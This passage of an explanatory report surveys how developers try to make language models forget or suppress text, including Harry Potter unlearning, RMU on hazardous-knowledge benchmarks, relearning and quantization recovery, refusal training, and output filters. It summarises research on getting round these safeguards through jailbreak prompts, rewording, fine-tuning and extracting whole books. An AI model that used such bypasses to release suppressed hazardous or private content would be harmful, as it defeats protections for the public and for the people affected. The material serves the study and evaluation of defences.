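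The companies have disclosed much less about how they do it. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements by several of them in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had filtered, how it had done so, how much it had removed or how it had checked the result. They also note that OpenAI reported extensive fine-tuning attacks on gpt-oss, its open-weight model, without giving the number of examples or training steps.

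Those details are needed to judge a claim that training data was filtered. A company could truthfully say it filtered for hazardous biology whether it dropped a few thousand documents that match a short list of words or a tenth of its data. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering tokens instead of documents was enough to raise the effect from thirtyfold to seven-thousandfold. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, so others can repeat their attacks and look for stronger ones.

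## Models fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter and hazardous knowledge

A filter helps only if the developer applies it before training. A developer who finds unwanted text in a finished model's training data would have to retrain the model from scratch, and training Llama-2-7b, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters, took Meta more than 184,000 processor-hours. Researchers have therefore tried to make existing models forget through a little further training. Two of the best-known attempts targeted the Harry Potter novels and knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. Both models did badly on their developers' own tests of the targeted subject and kept most of their general ability. Other researchers then found much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge still in the parameters.

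### Training a model away from a text

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, lowers the probability that a model gives to the texts in the forget set S. If p_θ(y | x) is the probability of the continuation y after the prompt x, the training minimizes

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, explain why training a model to make a text's words less likely works poorly on a novel. If the book contains the line "Hello. My name is Harry", making "Harry" less likely there does little to the model's knowledge of the plot but damages its grasp of the phrase "my name is". The same problem arises with most words in a novel, because a model predicts them from its general knowledge of English. Where the plot does matter, making one answer less likely may only promote another, so that a model that no longer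 names Ron as Harry's best friend names Hermione instead.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, since the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on text the model should retain, a method called gradient difference. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a benchmark on which gradient ascent alone wiped out nearly all of a model's useful performance. Adding a penalty for losing useful knowledge reduced that loss to 18%.

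Negative preference optimization, or NPO, limits the damage differently. Preference optimization normally trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) drops the better answer and treats each text in the forget set as a worse one. With p₀ for the model before treatment, the objective is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

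This loss can't fall below zero, and the push on each text weakens as the text becomes less likely. If r is the ratio in the inner brackets, the push is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as strong as under gradient ascent. This factor starts at 1. With β = 0.9, the setting in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), it falls to about 0.03 once the text is 100 times less likely than at the start. As β approaches zero, the push stays near full strength and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

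Both objectives lower probabilities from the original model's values, but neither includes an estimate of the probabilities that a model trained without the text would assign.

### Replacing Harry Potter with generic text

For every word in the books, Eldan and Russinovich tried to estimate what a model that had never trained on Harry Potter would have predicted next. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b to make these "generic predictions", which they estimated in two ways.

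The first way starts, oddly, by teaching the model more Harry Potter. Nobody knows how to subtract the books from a model directly, but adding them is easy. Further training on the books produces a "reinforced" model, which mentions Hogwarts at the slightest excuse. The words whose scores rose during this training are the ones tied to the books, so the method pushes them down:

$$g(t)=b(t)-\alpha\,\max\{0,\;q(t)-b(t)\}.$$

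For each possible next token t, b(t) is the original model's score, q(t) is the reinforced model's score and g(t) is the generic score. A model converts such scores to probabilities. The maximum replaces negative differences with zero, so a token whose score fell in the reinforced model keeps its original score. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5.

In an example with invented scores, the prompt is "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was". The original model scores "Harry" 6 and "Tom" 5, while the reinforced model scores them 9 and 4. The generic score for "Harry" is the original score minus five times the increase, or 6 − 5 × 3 = −9. "Tom" keeps its score of 5 because the reinforced model didn't raise it, and it becomes the new target.

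This method fails when the original model is already nearly certain of the next word. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", extra training hardly raises the score for "Ron", so the formula subtracts almost nothing from it. If the reinforced model raises only the score for "Hermione", the formula lowers that score, and "Ron" remains the most likely next word.

The second way handles those cases with a dictionary. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 read passages from the books, pick out names and expressions peculiar to them, and suggest bland substitutes. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The finished dictionary had about 1,500 entries. The two ideas then fit together like this:

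1. Translate a passage with the dictionary, run the original model on the translation, and record its scores for each next token.
2. Run the reinforced model on the untranslated passage, and use the formula to push down any token that it scores higher.
3. Take the top-scoring token at each position as the new target.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the *untranslated* passage with these targets.

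In the last step, the model learns to continue text about Hogwarts and Hermione as though it were any other story. Because the method replaces names, a passage in which Harry says "my name is Harry" would otherwise teach the model that people called Harry introduce themselves as Jon. To prevent this, the researchers left repeated names out of the training and made their substitutes less likely.

The fine-tuning took about one processor-hour. The researchers then gave the model 300 prompts based on passages from the books, such as the start of a scene in a Hogwarts classroom, and had GPT-4 grade how much familiarity each continuation revealed. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model described a British actor, writer and director. The probability that it would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to zero. General ability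 fell a little, for instance from 57.7% to 55.7% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday situations.

Eldan and Russinovich concluded that they had effectively erased the model's ability to produce or recall Harry Potter content, though they did find leaks. The treated model still named Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools and supplied "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult. The researchers suspected that the leaks came from material about the books that their forget set didn't cover. They also acknowledged that prompts alone might miss hidden knowledge, and published the model so that others could look for it.

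The researchers repeated the experiment on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained only on synthetic text, after adding the Harry Potter material themselves. The original Phi-1.5 would have been a useful comparison because it was close to a model retrained without that material, but they presented results only for Llama, for which no such model existed.

### What other questions brought out

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the treated model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. On their own measure of familiarity with Harry Potter, it scored 77% below the original. It also scored lower than the original when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, but this was a weak test because Llama-2 was poor in both languages. Prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions raised the score modestly, as did adding a plot summary or the opening lines of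 the first book.

Changing the type of question made a larger difference. A model gets a high familiarity score by using the books' vocabulary, which the fine-tuning had taught it to avoid, so Lynch and colleagues wrote trivia questions. When the fine-tuned model had to choose between two answers, most of its disadvantage relative to the original model disappeared. On short-answer questions, it did slightly better than the original.

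The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answer from the model's internal activity. On easy questions, the probes did as well with the fine-tuned model as with the original. The fine-tuning changed how the model continued a story set at Hogwarts but left it able to answer questions about Hogwarts. By this report's definitions, the fine-tuning suppressed the model's outputs, and did so for only one kind of prompt.

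Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They fine-tuned the treated model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the whole series, and its familiarity with Harry Potter rose almost to the level of the original Llama-2. Any model would learn something about Harry Potter from those sentences, so the fine-tuning could have restored old knowledge, added new knowledge, or both. The original Llama-2, when fine-tuned on the same sentences, still scored higher than the treated model.

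### Scrambling the model's internal activity

The second attempt targeted hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the multiple-choice test whose biology questions O'Brien and colleagues later used to check their filter. The full test has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four choices, so guessing scores 25%. The paper also introduced a method for lowering a model's score on the test.

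The method, now called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), works on the numbers inside the model instead of on its predicted words. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activity, to the next. Write h(x) for the activity of the model under treatment at one chosen layer when it processes the text x, and h₀(x) for the activity of the original model at the same place. The forget term is

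$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{hazardous}}\,\lVert h(x)-c\,u\rVert^2,$$

where u is a random direction, fixed at the start, and c sets how far to push along it. Text on the hazardous topic then produces much the same meaningless activity whatever it contains, and the later layers have little to work with. The retain term keeps activity on ordinary text where it was:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{ordinary}}\,\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

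Training minimizes L_forget + αL_retain, where α sets how strongly to protect ordinary text. The hazardous texts were biology research papers and documents about hacking, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The training data did not include the test questions. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to legitimate uses.

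The original version, CUT, had a more elaborate target. It compared the model's activity on "You are a novice at bioterrorism" with its activity on "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and pushed its activity on hazardous text in the novice direction. According to project notes copied by Ecosyste.ms, the developers simplified the method in April 2024 and found that the simpler version performed about as well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after treatment. The figures for RMU come from *Zephyr RMU*, the developers' description of the model they released.

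| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reproduces the result in a separate run of RMU on Zephyr-7B, after which the model scored 28.8% on both hazardous subjects and 56.8% on MMLU. The small fall in the MMLU average hides larger losses in some subjects. Li and colleagues found that CUT greatly lowered scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which test introductory knowledge that nobody meant to delete.

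Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge. Linear probes on the treated models did only slightly better than guessing, and they took this as a sign that the method does more than superficially hide information. An automated search for prompts that would draw out answers to hazardous questions succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the treated version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The search covered only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, so it is weak evidence. Li and colleagues conceded that CUT would not stop someone with the model's parameters from teaching the model the topic again.

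The probe result is weaker evidence of removal than it appears. A probe reads a model's internal activity, which RMU is designed to scramble on hazardous text, so a probe can fail even if the parameters that would normally turn that text into useful activity are almost intact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes fail on RMU models even though people have used carefully written prompts to get hazardous answers from the same models.

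A score close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, is also suspicious. It is a natural target if the aim is to make the model useless on the subject, but a reference model retrained without the data would probably score higher. It could still pick up clues from the answer choices, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models apparently did. Always choosing the longest answer would score above 31% on the biology questions, so a model that scores 31% has probably lost the ability to make sense of the questions, which a lack of biology knowledge alone would not cause.

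*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) still uses 25% as a stand-in for the retrained model's score because retraining is infeasible, but acknowledges that the real score would likely be higher. So a score near 25% may indicate good suppression, but it is a poor match to the standard for removal.

### Teaching some of the facts back and testing others

A relearning test is meant to show whether the knowledge is still in the model, but Lynch and colleagues' version left open where the recovered knowledge came from. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger split the forgotten facts at random into two groups, T and V, retrained the treated model on T only, and tested it on V.

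This depends on the facts being independent of each other. One of the datasets lists 20th-century events with the year of each, and learning when a treaty was signed doesn't help anyone work out when an unrelated bridge opened. If the treatment had removed both facts from the parameters, retraining on the treaty could teach the model how to answer this type of question, but it couldn't supply the year of the bridge. Any fact in V that comes back must therefore have still been in the parameters after the treatment. If the treatment had instead taught the model to avoid giving the right year in general, retraining on the treaty might undo that for the bridge as well.

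Deeb and Roger applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They did this with the historical years, with groups of subjects from MMLU, and with a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the final exam. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

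$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the treated model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in its original training, counting only treatments that lowered its accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Heavier treatment didn't help much. On the historical years, even when RMU was strengthened until the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep dropped to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

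The recovery rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80% and the treated one 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%. Guessing alone would give both models 25%, so the treated model has regained 45.4 of the original's 55 points above chance, or about 83%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Two checks support using this test to distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented people and gave them random birth years, which could not be inferred from other facts. A model that had never trained on these people scored at most 31.2% on the V group after retraining on the T group, only a few points above guessing. In the second, they deliberately hid knowledge in a model. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right, then made it withhold some of them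 by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly brought it back to 83%.

However, the first check covers only the invented birthdays. Nobody has a copy of Llama 3 that never trained on 20th-century history, so for the real facts, the researchers had to judge for themselves that T and V are independent. That judgement is easier to accept for a list of years than for questions about biology, where one fact may hint at another, though such hints would have to reveal a lot to explain the 88%.

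In the one encouraging result, gradient difference and training on wrong answers each brought the recovery rate for birthdays below 35%. If the original model got nearly all of the birthdays right, a model with no knowledge of them would have about the same recovery rate. RMU's recovery rate stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by brief fine-tuning are less deeply embedded and easier to remove. If so, testing a method on invented facts taught this way will overstate how well it removes facts from the original training.

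Failing to recover a fact doesn't prove that the model has lost it. An unlearning method that hid each fact in a separate part of the model might pass this test, because training the model to produce one fact again would not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger found no sign that current methods hide facts this way.

### Knowledge that returns without any lessons

Some forgotten knowledge returns without further training. Zhang and colleagues found this with quantization, a routine way of making a model smaller and less expensive to run by storing its parameters with fewer digits. They used gradient ascent and NPO to make models forget a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. When the methods included some protection for useful knowledge, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After quantization to 4 bits per parameter, the average was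 83%. One version of gradient ascent had cut knowledge of the novels to 13% of its original level, and quantization brought it back to about 89%.

The explanation is simple arithmetic. Quantization with N bits replaces each parameter w in a group by the nearest multiple of a fixed step:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Suppose the largest parameter in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits, the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1. If the treatment moved a parameter from 0.33 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3, so rounding erases the change. With 8 bits, the step would be 0.00625 and the two values would stay distinct. Developers deliberately keep changes small to preserve the model's usefulness, so the training moves parameters slowly and penalizes any loss of ability elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues argue that most parameters therefore stay so close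 to their old values that coarse rounding makes the treated model very like the original again.

This is cleaner evidence of what the parameters contain than any relearning test. Rounding a number to one decimal place can't teach a model the plot of a novel, so the knowledge must have come from the parameters. The result also complicates Deeb and Roger's encouraging one, because Zhang and colleagues had put the news articles and novels into their models by fine-tuning too, and that knowledge still came back.

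Larger changes to the parameters should survive rounding, so Zhang and colleagues tried making them. To limit the harm, they changed only the parts of the model that mattered most to the forget set. This reduced the recovery, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings, and the treated models were unstable.

Training on harmless text can have a similar effect, as it did on O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken model. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that retraining on harmless data also restored abilities that RMU and an older method, LLMU, had taken away. A developer might do this by accident, since businesses routinely fine-tune general models for their own purposes.

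Methods differ in which kind of further training they resist best. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) sorts them into three families: those that lower the probability of the unwanted text, such as NPO; those that disrupt the model's internal activity, such as RMU; and those that train the model to refuse or give a set reply. The first family was generally better at resisting retraining on the forgotten subject, and the second was better at resisting fine-tuning on unrelated text. These advantages are only relative, as the RMU results in the previous paragraph show. A developer who tests a treated model against only one kind of retraining could easily choose the kind that the method resists better.

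The form of the question matters in the same way. Lynch and colleagues had already shown this for Harry Potter with trivia questions, and *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* found that simple changes to the prompt, such as rewording or translating the questions, raised accuracy on forgotten subjects by up to 1,750%. That percentage sounds more dramatic than it should because the starting score was so low. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a score that rose by 1,750%, to 18.5 times its original value, must have started below about 5.4%, far worse than guessing on a four-choice test. A model that scores so low is probably not answering in the expected form, so part of the increase may come from getting it to answer at all.

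*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* argues that multiple-choice tests can miss the harm that NPO does to a model's ordinary writing, because a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may still choose the right answer. The tests also give a poor picture of models trained to refuse, because refusing isn't one of the four choices. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods which change the parameters still rest on the assumption that a model's answers to a set of held-out questions are enough to reveal what it knows.

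### Training a new model on the suppressed one's outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that these methods fail because they start from the old parameters, not because knowledge can't be removed from a language model after training.

The researchers first tested a better treatment than any developer could use in practice. They trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never trained on the unwanted material. This gave it an ideal target, in effect the retrained reference. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the unwanted ability back. Matching outputs therefore don't prove removal, since two models can behave almost identically on the prompts used for imitation while one retains knowledge that the other never had.

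Next they used an existing method to suppress the unwanted ability in one model, then trained a second model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the first one's outputs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of large models. The second model learned the abilities that the first still displayed but not the suppressed one, which fine-tuning could no longer restore quickly. The second model's parameters had never held the knowledge, and the outputs it was trained on contained little trace of it.

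Starting from random parameters means training a whole new model. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise called UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs":

1. Suppress the unwanted ability in the original model.
2. Make a copy and partly overwrite its parameters with random noise, which damages hidden and useful knowledge alike.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model until its useful abilities return.

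Adding more noise destroys more of what was hidden, but repairing the model then takes more computation. On language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. UNDO also made suppression harder to reverse on WMDP.

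That is a real advance on RMU, but it takes far more computation. If the same proportions held for Llama-2-7b, the treatment would take between 110,000 and 147,000 processor-hours, compared with about one for Eldan and Russinovich's method. A developer about to train a new model would do better to filter the data, which adds very little computation to training. Distillation makes more sense for a developer who can't label the whole dataset, or who was going to distil the model anyway and can suppress the unwanted ability first.

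The result also depends on how well the first step works. The student learns to copy the suppressed model's outputs, so if the training prompts happened to elicit Hogwarts trivia, a teacher like Eldan and Russinovich's, which still answers such questions, could pass those answers on. Subliminal learning is also a concern because it is much stronger when student and teacher start from the same parameters, and UNDO's student, a damaged copy of its teacher, keeps some of that shared starting point. Lee and colleagues tested whether particular abilities came back, which is the right test for hazardous biology but doesn't rule out the transfer of other traits.

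For the same reason, UNDO doesn't meet the formal condition for removal. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, which the forget set helped shape, so some of the forget set's influence can reach the student, with no proven limit on how much. Someone worried about weapons might reasonably accept this influence if the dangerous knowledge is as hard to restore as it would be in a filtered model, but a patient who wants her record to have no effect on a hospital's model would have less reason to accept it.

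## Filters and refusals around a model that has memorized text

A developer can also leave a memorized text in the parameters and try to keep it from reaching users. Developers usually do this by training the model to refuse requests for the text, comparing its output with an index of protected material, or blocking particular names. The more a model has memorized, the more these suppression methods have to block.

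### How much of a book a model can hold

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured this for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used as training data. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated p, the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. To do this, they multiplied the probabilities of the individual tokens, as Jha and colleagues did for songs.

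If a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, the probability p of generating the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a user could expect the exact passage about once in 194 tries. At 99% per token, p rises to about 61%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%.

They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for a novel as short as *The Great Gatsby*. A book's "coverage" is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one continuation with p at or above a chosen level. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

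| Model | Book | p at least 50% | p at least 10% | p at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.34% |

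All three models trained on Books3. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* reaches about 96%. Its coverage of most of the 200 books is closer to that of *Sandman Slim*. The same model had memorized only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3. An author can't learn much from that average, because the model could have memorized all of one book and almost none of another.

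High coverage doesn't by itself mean that anyone could extract the whole book, since each test supplies 50 tokens of the real text. But Cooper and colleagues did get Llama 3.1 70B to produce a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter*, starting from the first few words. They describe this as an extreme case.

Luck can't explain these results. When the researchers tested Llama models on a novel published in 2025, after training had ended, only the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of one in a quadrillion. The coverage figures are more likely to be too low than too high. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

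These models all continued text without refusals or filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that commercial chatbots can also have memorized long passages of books that their safeguards normally block.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training uses the same machinery as any other fine-tuning. The developer collects requests for the protected text and pairs each one with a refusal, such as "I can't reproduce that book". It mixes in harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything, and trains the model on both. If Q is the set of requests and r is the refusal, the first part of the training minimizes

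$$L_{\text{refuse}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in Q}\left[\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\right].$$

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the book's words. The refusal objective doesn't include those words, so a model can satisfy it and still recite the book almost as well as before. For this reason, Ren and colleagues class training on refusals, which they call "rejection fine-tuning", as suppression.

Suppose that before the training, a model always tries to answer requests for a certain passage and gets it exactly right half the time. Afterwards, it refuses 999 requests in 1,000. It now produces the passage for 0.05% of requests, which is below Cooper and colleagues' threshold, so someone who tested only with such requests would record no memorization. Yet when the model does answer, it may still get the passage exactly right half the time.

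Refusal training can catch requests that no list of forbidden strings would, because the model generalizes from its examples to new wordings and often to other languages. The same generalization causes two kinds of error. The model may answer a request it should refuse because it looks unlike the training examples, or refuse a harmless one that resembles them, such as a question about the plot or a request for a paragraph from a novel that is out of copyright. One of Rathi and Radford's models made this second kind of error.

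A developer can get a similar effect without any training by adding a standing instruction to every conversation. Bogen and colleagues describe such instructions as generally imprecise, and sometimes the instructions don't work at all.

### Checking output against an index

An output filter doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types, has one of the best-documented examples. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company added an option in June 2022 to block any suggestion of 150 characters or more that matched public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. The current version works like this:

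1. The model writes a suggestion.
2. A program takes the suggestion, together with some of the code around it, and looks for a match of about 150 characters in an index of all the public repositories on GitHub.com.
3. If it finds one, Copilot either discards the suggestion or shows it with links to the matching files and the name of their licence, depending on the user's settings.

GitHub reports that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions, so blocking them has little effect on most programmers. The filter catches long exact copies whether the model memorized them or produced them by coincidence. It can't catch code from private repositories or other websites, which its index doesn't include. It may also miss newly published code, since GitHub refreshes the index only every few months.

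The filter can also block code that the programmer has a right to use. Much public code carries a licence that allows reuse, and some routine tasks have a standard solution that thousands of people have written identically. GitHub conceded in 2022 that blocking didn't suit every use, and then added an option to see the source of a match instead (GitHub, 2023). This is a sensible change, because a programmer who knows the licence can decide whether to comply with it.

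### Near-copies that pass the check

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter to find out how much an exact-match check can achieve. It works during generation, whereas Copilot's filter examines a finished suggestion. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence that appears in the training data. If so, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model has to pick another.

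The opening of the Gettysburg Address provides an example, counting each word as one token. The model has written "Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought", and its next word would be "forth". That would complete a ten-word run from the training data, so the filter blocks it and the model writes "forward" instead. No run that includes "forward" matches the training data, so the model can continue with "on this continent, a new nation, conceived in Liberty". The next word, "and", would complete another ten-word run, so the model might write "&" instead. The filter has blocked every ten-word match, but anyone reading the result would still recognize Lincoln's speech.

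When Ippolito and colleagues blocked exact copies in the output of GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters, the models sometimes produced the same text with a misspelling, different punctuation or a synonym. They measured similarity to the original with BLEU, which scores overlapping runs of words and gives identical text a 1. The average score with the filter was about 0.6 for every size of model, while without the filter it rose as the models grew. The filter therefore reduced the similarity most for the large models, which had memorized the most, but it left much of the original wording in place.

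Models also produce near-copies when no filter is in place. When the researchers counted outputs with a BLEU score above 0.75 as copies, they found up to twice as many as an exact-match test had found. In the worst case, an exact-match filter would therefore have let through about half of the recognizable copies unaltered. The researchers chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and they warn that this threshold misses some copies and counts some texts that a human reader wouldn't.

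Copilot showed the same weakness in tests from 2022. With the blocking option switched on, it still produced memorized code that differed from the original in capitalization, spacing or small mistakes. GitHub has since updated the filter, so those tests don't show how often this happens now. The weakness comes from requiring an exact match, so a faster computer or a larger index wouldn't fix it.

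A looser match would catch more near-copies but also block more text that wasn't copied. Some runs of ten tokens are common phrases, and many more runs of five would be, as they were in Liu and colleagues' strictest filter. A developer could instead use a classifier, a second model trained to recognize the protected work in altered form. Bogen and colleagues point out that a classifier broad enough to catch every recognizable Spiderman would probably also block parodies and other superheroes in red and blue.

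### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed that it gave an error message and ended the conversation instead of writing the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports the same behaviour for Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names did not cause the error in OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies use its models. This is good evidence that the block was part of the ChatGPT product and that the models themselves could write the names.

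A block like this needs only a list of names and a program that looks for them in the conversation. OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer", and it removed the block within about a week of the first reports. It didn't explain why the other names were blocked. A spokesman said only that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, The New York Times, 2024).

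Two of the cases have a likely explanation. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, although he said that he had never sued and that the company had never contacted him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI blocked the name of Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, in response to his request for deletion. If that guess is right, OpenAI responded to a removal request by suppressing the model's output.

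The list reliably catches the exact name, but it can't catch a false story that identifies someone by their job and town. It also blocks everything true or useful that contains the name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. The block affects everyone with the name, including the person it is meant to protect. Turley complained that academics could be falsely named by the program and then "effectively erased" from it.

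### The case for filters

These failures don't justify abandoning filters. Removal would not have helped Hood, who was complaining about a false statement. If no training document contained it, the developer had no forget set to delete. Deleting the true reports about him could have made the problem worse, since language models tend to invent details about people they have little information on. Blocking his name was crude, but it stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation.

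Building a filter also takes far less work than retraining a large model. Ippolito and colleagues built theirs in a single pass over 800 gigabytes of training text, and found that it didn't reduce the models' performance on other tasks. When a filter makes a mistake, as OpenAI's did with "David Mayer", the developer can correct it without changing the model. To undo a bad round of fine-tuning, the developer has to restore an older copy of the model and lose whatever else the round achieved.

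How reliable a filter has to be depends on how much harm a single failure could do. Cooper and colleagues think it unlikely that many people will use a language model to get a pirated book, because there are easier ways to get one. A filter that stops ordinary requests would therefore prevent most of the practical harm to the publisher, even if a determined user could get around it. A filter that hides a woman's address from a violent former partner has to be much more reliable, because he could find her after seeing the address once.

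### The record that a filter has to keep

A filter can't recognize a text unless the developer keeps some record of it. Bogen and colleagues note that this can put two privacy goals in conflict, since keeping information out of the output may require a company to retain what someone wants deleted. A developer who retrained a model without any pictures of Spiderman would still need a filter to block images of him, and that filter would contain the information about his appearance that had been removed from the model.

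GitHub refreshes its index only every few months, so the index can still return matches for code that its owner has since deleted. This is partly useful for a matching filter, because the model may have memorized the code before the owner took it down.

A developer can block memorized text without storing the full text. Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, which is a long row of positions that start out blank. To add a phrase, a program converts it into several positions and marks them. To check a phrase, the program converts it the same way and looks at those positions. If any is blank, the phrase was never added. If all are marked, the phrase was probably added, though other phrases may have marked the same positions. The filter therefore catches every phrase that was added, but occasionally blocks others too.

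The filter's record of the training data took up only 1.6 gigabytes because it left out rare text. In the main experiments, it held only ten-token sequences that appeared at least ten times in the training data, because models mostly memorize repeated text. Storing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The smaller record works better for widely copied text, such as song lyrics and software licences, but it would let through a private letter that appears on only one web page.

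A Bloom filter doesn't contain readable text, but anyone who has it can test guesses against it, and a more accurate filter reveals more. Suppose it holds Susan's phone number and the area code is known. A computer can quickly try all 10 million possible values for the other seven digits. If the filter gives a false match 1% of the time, about 100,000 wrong numbers will match along with hers, so she is reasonably well hidden. If it gives a false match once in a billion tries, hers will probably be the only match.

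Refusal training gives a model more training data about the person it is supposed to have forgotten. To teach a model to refuse questions about Susan, the developer has to write examples that mention her and train the model on them.

Whether any of this conflicts with a right to deletion is a legal question. In practice, a short list that a few employees can see and that is used only to block output threatens Susan much less than a chatbot that gives her number to strangers. But the list is still a record of her number, so a company that keeps it can't truthfully tell her that it has deleted everything.

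### Models that anyone can download

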